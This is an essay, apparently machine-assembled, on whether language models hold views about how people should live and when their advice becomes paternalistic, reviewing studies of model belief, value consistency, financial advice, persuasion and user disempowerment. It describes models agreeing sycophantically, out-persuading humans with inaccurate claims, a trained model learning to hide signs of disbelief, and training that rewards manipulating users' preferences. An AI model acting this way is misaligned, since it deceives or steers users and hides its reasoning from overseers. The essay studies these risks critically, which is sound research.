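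The standards come closest to agreeing when she is wrong about a fact that matters to a goal she already has. If she works late only to win a partnership that has already gone to someone else, A+ would want her to stop, and Bernheim and Rangel would have grounds to set her choice aside. Wentworth would presumably also want her to know that the partnership is gone, because he advises people to think about how well their values will be satisfied in the long run. A model could point out such a mistake without taking a side on how to live, although someone would still have to establish what her goal was. If she knows the facts and cancels dinner anyway, a model can call that a mistake only by favouring one of these standards over others that she could reasonably hold.

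## When can a model be said to hold such a view?

A model may call the lawyer's late evenings a mistake without holding any view about how people live, because a language model can write in favour of nearly anything. People also say things they don't believe when they act in a play or want to please somebody.

Minton (2026), in *What Claudes Notice About Humans*, gives a small example. He had seen someone, he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggest that language models might have insights into human psychology that most people lack, because they learn from far more text than anyone could read. So he asked Anthropic's Claude for such insights, especially ones that even psychologists underappreciate, and published six of them in May 2026.

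One of Claude's claims was that people will accept financial ruin, bad health and decades of unhappiness to avoid admitting that an earlier choice was a mistake. According to Claude, they stay in doctoral programmes they hate, careers that no longer fit and dead marriages because leaving would mean rewriting too much of the story they tell about themselves. In its view, any practical reasons they give, such as the cost of leaving, are excuses they find afterwards. Another claim was that once people get something they wanted for years, they remember having wanted it only mildly.

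These claims may be true. Levitt's undecided volunteers were happier when a coin toss came up in favour of a change. They may have been undecided because they were protecting a story about themselves, though they could equally have been afraid of making things worse. But the fact that Claude produced the claims is very little evidence that they are true or that Claude holds them.

Minton had asked for surprises, so Claude was unlikely to answer that most people stay in bad jobs because they need the money, though that may be true. Claude also appealed to what "the corpus" of personal writing suggests, as if it had counted examples, but a trained model can't search its training text. Even a real count could mislead, since people probably write more about a marriage they couldn't leave than about one that suited them.

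The claim is also hard to refute. If someone says she stays in her career because of her mortgage, by Claude's account this is an excuse. If she leaves and says her parents pushed her into it, this is a rewritten memory. Claude mentioned contrary evidence from research on people who revise their view of themselves after a trauma. It also conceded that, on a strict reading, all its insights were "framing differences rather than discoveries", because psychologists already have the components.

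### Whether a model can believe anything

A model can do four things with a claim like this. It can *produce* the sentence, as Claude did. It can *represent* the sentence as true, meaning that its internal activity marks the sentence the way it marks other true sentences. It can *keep to* the claim when people reword the question or argue against it. And it can *use* the claim, so that its advice and actions differ from what they would be if it took the claim to be false. A model may do some of these without the others, just as a person can sincerely praise exercise but never do any.

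Some researchers doubt that any of this could amount to belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". They reply that this confuses what a system was trained for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth about many things. Similarly, a model might predict text better by keeping track of what is true.

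That is a good answer to the argument from training, but it only shows that a model could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model does. Sceptics such as the linguist Emily Bender doubt that a model's words refer to anything or that it intends to communicate. On that view, a model that has never had a friend isn't really talking about friendship when it advises the lawyer. In reply, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the modest position that belief may be a fairly undemanding state, unlike conscious experience. We already credit animals with beliefs without supposing that theirs are just like ours.

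Another approach is to ask whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict what it will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in three settings, including screening patients for kidney disease and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases in a setting, they gave a model 16 tasks, some requiring a probability and others a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, from its answers to some of the tasks and used it to predict its answers to the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

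A sceptic can accept this result and still deny that the models believe anything, since we can also predict what a thermostat will do by supposing it believes the room is cold. But the result counts against the idea that a capable model's answers are unrelated to one another. The method also suits claims about how people live, because it tests whether a model's answers fit together and doesn't require anyone to know whether they are true.

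It is less clear what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder found that the inferred belief changes as a model reasons, so two conversations with the same model could end with different inferred beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Even if Claude believed its claim about unhappy lives while answering Minton, it may not have believed it in other conversations.

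### Looking for the claim inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking at a model's internal activity, because we can't pay a model for honest answers as we can pay a person. Researchers often do this with a *probe*, a small statistical model that learns to tell from that activity whether a sentence is true or false. They train it on sentences already known to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France".

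Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for calling a representation that a probe finds in a model belief-like. The representation should be accurate about settled facts, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in deciding what to output. These requirements are matters of degree. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that probes with over 80 percent accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, roughly chance, on sentences containing "not". Those probes had learned something other than truth that correlated with it in the original sentences.

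This is a serious problem for a claim like Claude's, because "most people pursue the wrong goals" is disputed and so can't be used to test accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins" for the same reason. They also warn that a probe trained on settled facts may detect a property such as "true and believed by most Westerners" instead of truth. Many people say that we chase the wrong things, so a probe that partly detects popular opinion could classify the claim as true whether or not the model believes it.

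Changing the internal activity is a better test than reading it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends a newspaper, it probably used that representation to choose the umbrella. Researchers could do the same with "people usually know what is good for them" and see whether the model's advice to the lawyer changes. If it doesn't, the representation probably had little effect on the advice.

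### Keeping to a claim under pressure

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how deeply models believe false facts that researchers give them, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. In one method, they put the fact in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 prompts. In another, they trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true.

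Both methods led the model to use many of the facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Ordinary probes also classified most of the facts as true with either method. But when a second model argued against a fact over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the trained model usually defended it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Telling the trained model that someone had just taught it something false made little difference. Training worked less well for facts that contradict basic science, such as a false law of gravity.

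So a model can represent a claim as true by the usual measure and still drop it after a short argument. We would therefore learn more about Claude's claim by arguing with Claude than from how well Claude phrased it. But Slocum and colleagues studied only isolated facts and say they didn't cover normative beliefs, so their findings may not apply to the claim that people waste their lives, which is partly a judgement about what a life is for.

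Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show why a model's behaviour can be misleading. An ordinary model often acts on a false fact in its prompt, but its answers almost always mention that the fact came from there. They trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time, and then put new false facts in its prompt. On simple questions, it acted on a new fact without mentioning the prompt 86 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the original model.

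The researchers then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and its scores rose on several tests. They warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the model may have learned to hide signs of disbelief. They separately examined the model's internal activity and found no sign that it took the facts to be false, but they treat this evidence as only suggestive. Developers' rules about when a model may give opinions create a similar problem, because a model trained to stay neutral may lean one way without saying so.

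### What models say and what they choose

A view that a model uses should also affect its choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models general questions, each worded in ten ways, and then gave them scenarios in which the same principles applied. The gap between how often a model endorsed a principle in the general questions and how often it followed that principle in the scenarios averaged 37.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 35.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

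These figures probably exaggerate the inconsistency. One general question was whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the matching scenario, the model had to choose, as Peter, between Veronica, who earns more, and Flora, who is more attractive. A model could think that most people put looks first and still choose Veronica without contradicting itself. Similarly, its opinion of how people live can differ from its advice to one lawyer. Random variation in the answers also tends to increase the figures, because they measure the size of the gap and ignore its direction.

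The result also depends on which answers the researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, once by what the model said and once by what it chose in dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one value each time, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also say that two values were equal or that it depends. But when models could decline to choose in the dilemmas as well, many declined so often that their correlations fell to around zero or below.

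Changing the answer options can therefore make a model look hypocritical or principled. Researchers who want to know whether a model thinks people pursue the wrong goals should let it answer that it can't tell, because forcing it to choose may produce an opinion it didn't already hold.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the scenarios in Gu and colleagues' study were hypothetical, so the models faced no consequences. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. The models tended to avoid questions that called for an ethical judgement and questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The second kind scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar questions on a rating scale like the one used in chess, which means a model would pick the question with the unwelcome answer only about one time in seven. The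 exact figure is uncertain because the models disagreed to some extent about which questions were of this kind.

A model might therefore tell Minton, who asked for uncomfortable insights, that people waste decades, but avoid the subject with a lawyer who may be wasting hers. Asking the model to explain its choices may not settle whether it holds the view. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues worked out which trade-offs models were making in medical decisions. Many models were fairly consistent but had significant weaknesses in reporting those trade-offs faithfully.

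### Advice that nobody asked for

A view can also appear in a model's behaviour when nobody has asked about it. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write the messages they would send to a language model for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated working lives and retirements, including job losses and market falls. At each stage, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash advised the simulated people by answering messages from real people in similar situations.

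MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that 6 percent of the 1,000 participants mentioned liquidity (money they could get at quickly), compared with 83 percent of the models' answers. For saving, the figures were 20 and 76 percent. In the simulations, most people over 30 who followed the advice built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than a million dollars. By comparison, *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that around 40 percent of the people who wrote the messages had less than $10,000 saved.

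The models behaved as if they thought people save too little and keep too little cash available. That resembles the claim that people pursue the wrong things, though it concerns money and is much easier to defend. The models' behaviour is also better evidence of a view than Claude's answer to Minton, because they raised these subjects themselves, without being asked for an opinion about people.

But a model can raise a subject without judging that someone has got it wrong, just as a doctor may ask every patient about smoking, including those who have never smoked. Also, one of the messages had to be about spending and saving, so we would expect the answers to discuss saving. This makes the figure for saving weaker than it looks, and liquidity the better example.

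The models' retirement advice suggests that they were partly following rules of thumb. They told retired people to spend their savings more slowly than economic theory recommends, often citing the common rule that withdrawing 3 to 4 percent a year is safe. Someone who wants people to save so that they can later have what they want should also encourage them to spend those savings in retirement. A person who followed the models' advice throughout might do without things for forty years and die with much of the money unspent.

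The advice also depended on who was asking. Messages written by women led to nearly $60,000 less simulated wealth than messages by men, mainly because the models recommended fewer shares. Choukhmane and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the difference in recommended shares to how men and women wrote and one-third to gender labels on otherwise identical messages. Women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", and men words such as "strategy" and "crypto". A human adviser would also respond to such hints, sometimes reasonably. But this means the models were more consistent in generally favouring saving than in how much risk they advised people to take.

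### Where such a view could come from

The simplest explanation, and the most favourable to the model, is that it inferred the view from evidence. Economists have argued that many people save too little, and a model that learned from their work could reach the same conclusion. This explanation is less plausible for the broader claim that most people pursue the wrong goals. Research falls far short of showing that, so a model that confidently makes the claim probably did not reach it by weighing the research.

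The model may instead be echoing what people write. Tim de Silva, one of the researchers on the financial study, told Blumberg that the models' bias towards saving is perhaps unsurprising, since many of the texts they learned from say that most people don't save enough. Sermons warn against greed, and advice columnists mostly hear from people with problems. A lawyer who enjoyed her promotion and kept her friends has little reason to write in. Even if every writer were honest, a model that learned from them would get too gloomy a picture of how people's goals turn out.

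*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence, on another subject, that models echo their training text. Ten models booked outings for users who didn't mention animal welfare. The models were more likely to avoid an activity that harms animals if its harm had received more attention in the news, in web searches and on Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.58, but across only 13 scenarios, and the researchers couldn't examine the training text.

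A model can hold a view even if it is repeating what it read in training. Slocum and colleagues gave a model persistent false beliefs simply by training it on documents, and people also get many of their convictions from sermons and their parents. If a model's opinion of human lives comes from advice columns, the model may well keep that opinion when challenged and give advice based on it, though we would have less reason to think the opinion true.

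Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, is different because the model may hold no lasting view. It might tell a tired lawyer that ambition is a trap and tell her ambitious colleague that hard work pays off. Minton's request shows a related problem, since a model can satisfy someone who wants a surprise without knowing which view he holds. The financial advice is harder to explain this way, because most users gave no sign of wanting to hear about liquidity. But raters may have liked prudent advice during training, so the models could still have learned it from their approval.

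The view could also belong to a character that the model plays. In the travel study, an agent choosing at random would have avoided harming animals 65 percent of the time, and no model did better. When the researchers told the models that they worked for a company that cares about people, animals and places, the models' scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, although the requests and options were the same. The earlier low scores may partly reflect obedience, since the harmful outing was always the closest match to the user's request.

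How deeply a model takes on a character depends on how it acquires the character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and tested it on beliefs common in their time that are now known to be false. After training on 300 answers in character, the model nearly always identified itself as the right person. But when it stated one of these beliefs and was then asked if it was sure, it defended the belief only 14.2 percent of the time. When it was also trained on a short description of the character's outlook and on descriptions of itself as that character, the figure rose to 62.3 percent, with a small shift in what probes of its internal activations classified as true. A developer who trains an assistant to be a wise and slightly melancholy counsellor could therefore be giving it some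 of a counsellor's beliefs as well as the tone.

### A test with the opposite claim

Researchers could separate these explanations by testing each claim against its opposite. For example, they could ask the model to divide 100 percent among three options. The first is that most adults put most of their effort into goals they would reject after informed and unhurried thought, the second is that most adults put it into goals they would endorse after such thought, and the third is that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

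The researchers would first ask about both claims in many wordings and through different tasks, such as grading essays, forecasting surveys and placing imaginary bets. They could use Smolin and Wilder's method to check whether one number inferred from half of the tasks predicts the model's responses on the rest. They would also reverse Minton's request and ask the model for overlooked insights into how well people choose their lives. If it answers just as fluently, its answer to the original request shows only that it can write on demand.

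Next, a user would say which of the two claims they believe, without giving reasons. Suppose the model rates the gloomy claim 60 percent likely when the user states no opinion, 85 percent when the user believes it and 25 percent when the user believes the opposite. The user's opinion then moves the answer by 60 points, so little of the answer can be called the model's own view. If the three figures are instead 60, 63 and 58, agreement with the user doesn't explain the model's answer.

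To test whether a model infers the gloomy claim from evidence or merely echoes it, the researchers would train copies of the model on extra documents. One copy would get hundreds of vivid memoirs that support the claim and a few reports of a large, careful survey that supports the opposite. Another would get hundreds of cheerful memoirs and a few reports of a gloomy survey. A model that infers from evidence should mostly follow the survey in both cases, and one that echoes should follow the memoirs. Both versions are needed because a model that already favoured the gloomy claim would seem to follow the evidence whenever the survey was gloomy. Putting the documents in the prompt would take less work, but Sutradhar and Roger's results suggest that the model might go along with them without being convinced.

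Finally, developers could compare the model before and after they train its character, and train further copies to be either a reflective counsellor or a brisk careers coach. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | User believes the opposite | Memoirs and survey conflict | Developer trains another character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from evidence | Little change | Follows the survey | Little change |
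| Echo of common writing | Little change | Follows the memoirs | Little change |
| Agreement with the user | Changes sides | Little change unless the user takes a side | Little change |
| Trained persona | Little change | Depends on the character | Changes with the character |

Real models will probably show a mixture. A character can include a habit of agreeing with people or a respect for good surveys, so the researchers would have to compare the sizes of the effects.

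All this still concerns what the model says, so the researchers would also need to observe its advice. They could write ordinary-sounding requests that mention neither claim. In one, our lawyer works late on four evenings in five, says that friendship matters most and asks how to prepare for a promotion. In the matching request, a lawyer sees friends on four evenings in five, says that her career matters most and asks for help planning a holiday with those friends. In a second pair, each lawyer spends most evenings on what she says matters most. People who don't know the study's purpose would record whether the advice suggests that the lawyer is going wrong.

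If the model raises doubts with 60 percent of the lawyers who neglect their friends and 60 percent of those who neglect their careers, it is responding to the mismatch between what they say matters to them and how they spend their time. If the figures are 60 and 20 percent, it is biased against ambition. If it also raises doubts with lawyers who spend their time on what they say matters, it may be treating people in general as mistaken about their lives. A model with any of these three views could tell our lawyer to go home earlier.

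The same control would improve the financial research. The models mentioned saving and liquidity to people who hadn't brought them up, but we don't know what they would tell a user who saves half of her income and never mentions enjoying any of it. If they urged her to spend more, they would seem to be adding whatever a user leaves out. If they praised her and recommended a high-yield savings account, it would be easier to say that they hold a view in favour of saving, though that view would serve her badly.

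## When does the judgement become an imposition?

A model could have good evidence that the lawyer is neglecting something she values and still wrong her by acting on it. Paternalism means interfering with or steering a person for her own good without her consent. The best-known arguments against it are about governments and neighbours, who can punish or shun people. A chatbot can only talk, so it isn't obvious how far those arguments apply.

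### Mill and Berlin

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely for her own good. One of his reasons was that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general beliefs about people, which may be wrong or may not apply to her. For example, a colleague may know that many lawyers regret working late, but not that this one dreads going home to an empty flat.

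This reason would weaken if someone knew her better than she knows herself. A model that had read her messages for ten years might remember things she has forgotten. But giving GPT-5.4 personal details about each respondent hardly improved its predictions of which life that person would choose, so Mill's presumption still looks sound for large decisions.

Mill's other reason is that people develop judgement and self-control by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. He says that someone who lets others choose her plan of life needs only an ape's talent for imitation. He admits that others might guide her along a good path, but doubts what she would then be worth as a human being. So even an adviser who knew everything could harm her by leaving her nothing to decide. A hedonist need not accept this argument, since it assumes that choosing is valuable apart from how it feels.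 The harm also depends on how much others decide, since most of us let doctors choose our antibiotics and are no worse for it.

Mill thought we may reason with someone who is making a mess of her life, plead with her, and press our opinion on her uninvited, provided that she makes the final decision. By this rule, a friend may tell the lawyer that she is wasting her evenings, and it seems a chatbot may too. But Mill also feared public opinion, which he thought could control people more thoroughly than the law does. An assistant that hundreds of millions of people consult may be more like public opinion than a friend.

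The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described a different danger in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. It begins with the harmless idea that people are free when they govern themselves. This suggests a self that governs, usually reason or long-term planning, and a self that needs governing, such as impulse. People are then tempted to call the governing self the "real" one, and to claim they know what another person's real self wants.

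Berlin accepts that we may sometimes coerce people for a goal they would pursue if they were better informed. He objects to the further claim that their real selves have already agreed to this, so it isn't coercion. Anyone who believes that can ignore what people actually want, bully them in the name of their real selves, and treat any protest as evidence of how little they know themselves.

Theories of idealised desire make it easy to treat what a person would want if she were better informed as what she already wants, though they don't require it. Railton's informed adviser might want the lawyer to go home. That doesn't mean she already wants to go home, or that someone who takes away her office pass is doing what she asked. Socrates took a similar step when he told Polus that Polus already agreed with him.

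Berlin was warning about how people misuse the idea of a divided will. He did not show that nobody has one, and Frankfurt's unwilling addict plainly does. But the addict says so himself, and we can check by asking him.

### Means and ends

The usual defence of well-meant interference is that it can help people get what they already want. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend *nudges*, which change how options are presented without removing any. The aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein compares a good nudge to a satnav, which suggests a route to the driver's chosen destination but lets her take another.

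Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi tried such a scheme with employees who had declined to start saving more for retirement immediately. Employees could commit part of their future pay rises to their pensions and leave the scheme whenever they liked. Most joined, and over 40 months their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay. This hardly seems an imposition, since they signed up in advance and few left.

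The philosopher Gerald Dworkin separates weak paternalism, which interferes only with the means people choose, from strong paternalism, which also overrides their ends. A weak paternalist might force a driver to wear a seat belt if she cares more about safety than convenience but doesn't bother to put it on. A strong paternalist would also make a motorcyclist wear a helmet when he really prefers the wind in his hair to safety. Mill allowed a little weak paternalism. If someone is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, we may grab him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, we should warn him and let him decide.

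The distinction works well when the senior partner has secretly promised the partnership to someone else, because the lawyer would want to know that she can't win it by working late.

It works less well for the rest of her week. Suppose a model suggests that she could keep up her friendship more efficiently with a phone call every Sunday. This treats dinner as only a means to friendship, but dinner with a friend is part of the friendship itself, and without it she would have a different friendship. Similarly, the difficult brief may help her win promotion, but she may also love working on it, so a quicker route to promotion that skipped the brief would deprive her of something she wants.

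A further difficulty is that any end can look like a means to something broader.

| How the adviser describes her end | What the adviser can call a better means |
|---|---|
| Winning this partnership | Taking the cases that the partners notice |
| Earning the respect of people she admires | Leaving to teach law |
| Living well | Almost anything, including giving up law |

All three descriptions may be true of her. But the broader the description, the more of her life counts as a means, and an adviser who picks the broadest can replace everything she is doing while claiming to respect her ends. This is the slide Berlin described, except that the adviser uses no force. The adviser can simply say that there are better ways to live well, without calling her ambition mistaken, and "well" can reflect the adviser's own conception of the good.

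The distinction between means and ends is therefore useful only if someone says which end the advice assumes and the lawyer can answer that she wants something else. But she may name one end on Sunday and another on Thursday. She may also come to approve of whatever the adviser steered her towards. If she takes up teaching and grows to love it, she will judge herself better off, but she might have thought the same if she had stayed in law and become a partner.

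### One adviser for everybody

A model with opinions about how people should live differs from a friend or parent partly because it advises many more people. Suppose 1,000 lawyers each ask a different friend for advice, and each friend has a 10 percent chance of being unreasonably hostile to ambition. About 100 of the lawyers get slanted advice. If they all ask one model with the same chance of that bias, there is a 10 percent chance that all 1,000 get slanted advice. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but with many advisers, the lawyers can compare the advice they got and see how different choices turn out. Mill valued variety in ways of living because it gives people this kind of evidence about what suits them.

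The example is exaggerated, since a model varies its answers and people can choose between models from several companies. A developer can also measure a model's bias and correct it for everyone, which nobody can do for a thousand friends. But models from different companies may share a bias. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave similar financial advice, and both emphasised cash reserves, which few people had asked about.

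Models are also very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them. The humans included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

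Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead, but they matched it only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as they did. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21.

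The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Groups of persuaders that made more claims persuaded more. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

This matters for Mill's permission to persuade. He allowed people to press their opinions on the lawyer because she would still weigh them and decide. If a model gives her thirty reasons to go home before she has answered the first, and the false ones work as well as the true ones, she still formally makes the final decision, but without having weighed much. Her decision might even be right, but Mill's second reason for leaving it to her would no longer apply.

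The experiments don't show that a chatbot could talk her out of her career. The conversations were about public policy, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, as she does about her own evenings. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. But she could resign before the effect fades, and she may talk to her assistant every day. The participants did not have months of conversations with an assistant that knew them, so the experiments leave open how far such effects build up.

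A developer can decide which positions its model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply persuasive AI could therefore gain power even if everyone has equal access to it. They have political campaigns in mind, but the same applies to opinions about ambition and friendship, and so to the written rules developers use to govern those opinions.

### Changing the judge

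An adviser can also change the preferences by which people later judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem formally. At each step *t*, a system takes an action *a*(*t*), and the person is in a cognitive state θ(*t*), which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. The action can change both the world and her cognitive state. Her reward function *R* depends on that state, so she may hate an action today and welcome it next year. To score a whole series of actions, somebody has to choose whose evaluation counts. Leaving out the state of the world, the total could be

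the sum of *R*(*a*(*t*), θ(0)), judged by the person as she was at the start,

the sum of *R*(*a*(*t*), θ(*t*)), judged by the person as she is at each step, or

the sum of *R*(*a*(*t*), θ(end)), judged by the person she has become.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He starts out disliking them and scores the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. The total for ten is −1,000 by his original preferences, 800 if we use the score he gives each one when he sees it, and 1,000 by the preferences he ends up with. A system trained to maximise either of the last two totals would learn to convert him.

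Suppose that changing someone's preferences lowers the score once by *C* and then raises it by *g* at every later step. The change increases the total score if more than *C*/*g* later steps count, so even a small gain is enough when the horizon is long. Carroll and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a fairly broad class of cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back. Ordinary training towards a high score is enough to produce manipulation, even if nobody intends it.

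Counting only Bob's original preferences could rule out changes that seem good for him. Suppose the system offers him piano lessons instead, with the same scores as before. He dreads the first lesson but comes to love the rest. This change looks like education, and holding him to his original preferences would deprive him of music. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the story can change our opinion of the influence while the mathematics stays the same. We therefore need more than the scores to judge which kind of influence is legitimate.

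Serving original preferences can also make a person miserable. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his original preferences pushes him to become one. He hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him to stay in it because the earlier Derek would have wanted that.

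The paper compares eight ways to score a system and finds fault with all of them. The most cautious lets the system act only if every version of the person that could result would rate its conduct at least as highly as doing nothing. Under this rule, the lawyer's assistant could probably tell her about the secret promise, since both her ambitious and her sociable self would be glad to know. But it could not urge her to care less about her career, because the ambitious self would object. The rule is attractive, but it may forbid much good advice, and in Bob's case it forbids the system from acting at all.

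These toy examples prove that such failures are possible, but they provide no evidence of how often real assistants cause them. Still, the way developers train language models has something in common with scoring by the final self. A rater usually judges a reply after reading it, so a reply that persuades her of its merits has an advantage.

### What happens in real conversations

People who use chatbots often ask for interference, unlike the people in Mill's and Berlin's examples. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper counts a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs about reality less accurate, her value judgements less true to her own values, or her actions less in keeping with those values.

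Anthropic's summary of the research illustrates this with someone wondering whether to quit her job. Claude might give her false ideas about her suitability for other work, which would distort her beliefs. She might begin to put pay and titles above the creative fulfilment she really cares about, which would distort her value judgement. Or she might send a cover letter written by Claude that leaves out what drives her, which would distort her action.

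The researchers couldn't see people's true values in a transcript, so they measured the *potential* for distortion. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The last column of the table converts the severe rates into daily counts for a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

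| Potential distortion | An example of a severe case | Rate of severe cases | Severe cases per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | About 77,000 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's view of right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 | About 48,000 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 17,000 |

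Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. A question about cancelled dinners belongs to the relationships and lifestyle category, which had the highest risk.

In most of these cases, users asked Claude whether they were wrong, what they should do or what to write, and they usually accepted the answer. Claude told some of them that their partners were toxic or that they should leave. It is harder to call this paternalism when they had asked for its view. Mill thought that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, and someone who lets an assistant make all her decisions is doing something faintly similar. But she can stop at any time,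 and Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to somebody is not disempowering in itself.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of approving ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had already acted against her values or adopted a judgement that wasn't hers. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, and one recurring comment was "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A developer that relied on early ratings would therefore reinforce behaviour that some users later regret.

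The researchers tested whether this happens with one of the models that Anthropic uses to score replies in training. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, then selected the replies that the model scored highest. These were about as disempowering as the replies as a whole. That is a better result than the users' ratings would suggest, but it means that training on such scores wouldn't remove the problem.

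The main limitation is that a conversation with the potential for harm may not cause any. Someone may ask Claude to script a difficult message and remain glad that she sent it. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of a regretted or misaligned action in 0.018 percent. They found no confirmed cases for value judgements. The real figures are probably higher, because a user would have to return to the same conversation and say what had gone wrong. In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gives ratings could explain this.

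The automated ratings were within one level of the human ratings, on a four-level scale, more than 95 percent of the time. This is a lenient test, because rating a harmless conversation "mild" still counts as a match. The study also did not compare AI with human advisers. Friends also call each other's partners toxic, and nobody knows how often this distorts someone's values.

The scale includes a view about how people should live. A conversation gets the best rating for value judgements if the assistant helps the user to clarify her own values without imposing a judgement. If the lawyer asked whether it was unkind to cancel dinner for the third time, a plain "yes" could count against the assistant even if she would agree after thinking it over. Sharma and colleagues say openly that they think each person has to discover her values for herself. Mill would probably approve, but someone who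 believes a good life consists in following a religious teacher might not.

### Being told what one wants

Some critics object to the judgement itself, even if it comes without pressure. *You are not too “irrational” to know your preferences*, an essay by a therapist with 13 years of experience, argues that people often use words such as "rational" to shame others out of what they want. In its example, Ash wants an ice cream, and Bryce tells her that she evolved to crave sugar and could spend the money on malaria nets. When she says she still wants one, he calls that stupid. The essay replies that wants are feelings, so they can't be irrational, although beliefs and plans can be. It says that anyone who calls a person's conduct irrational should first show that they understand her goals, and then that they know something she doesn't about why she will fail to achieve them.

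The lawyer's model would meet this standard if it told her about the secret promise. Telling her that people like her usually regret working late would meet it only if the model had reason to think this applied to her.

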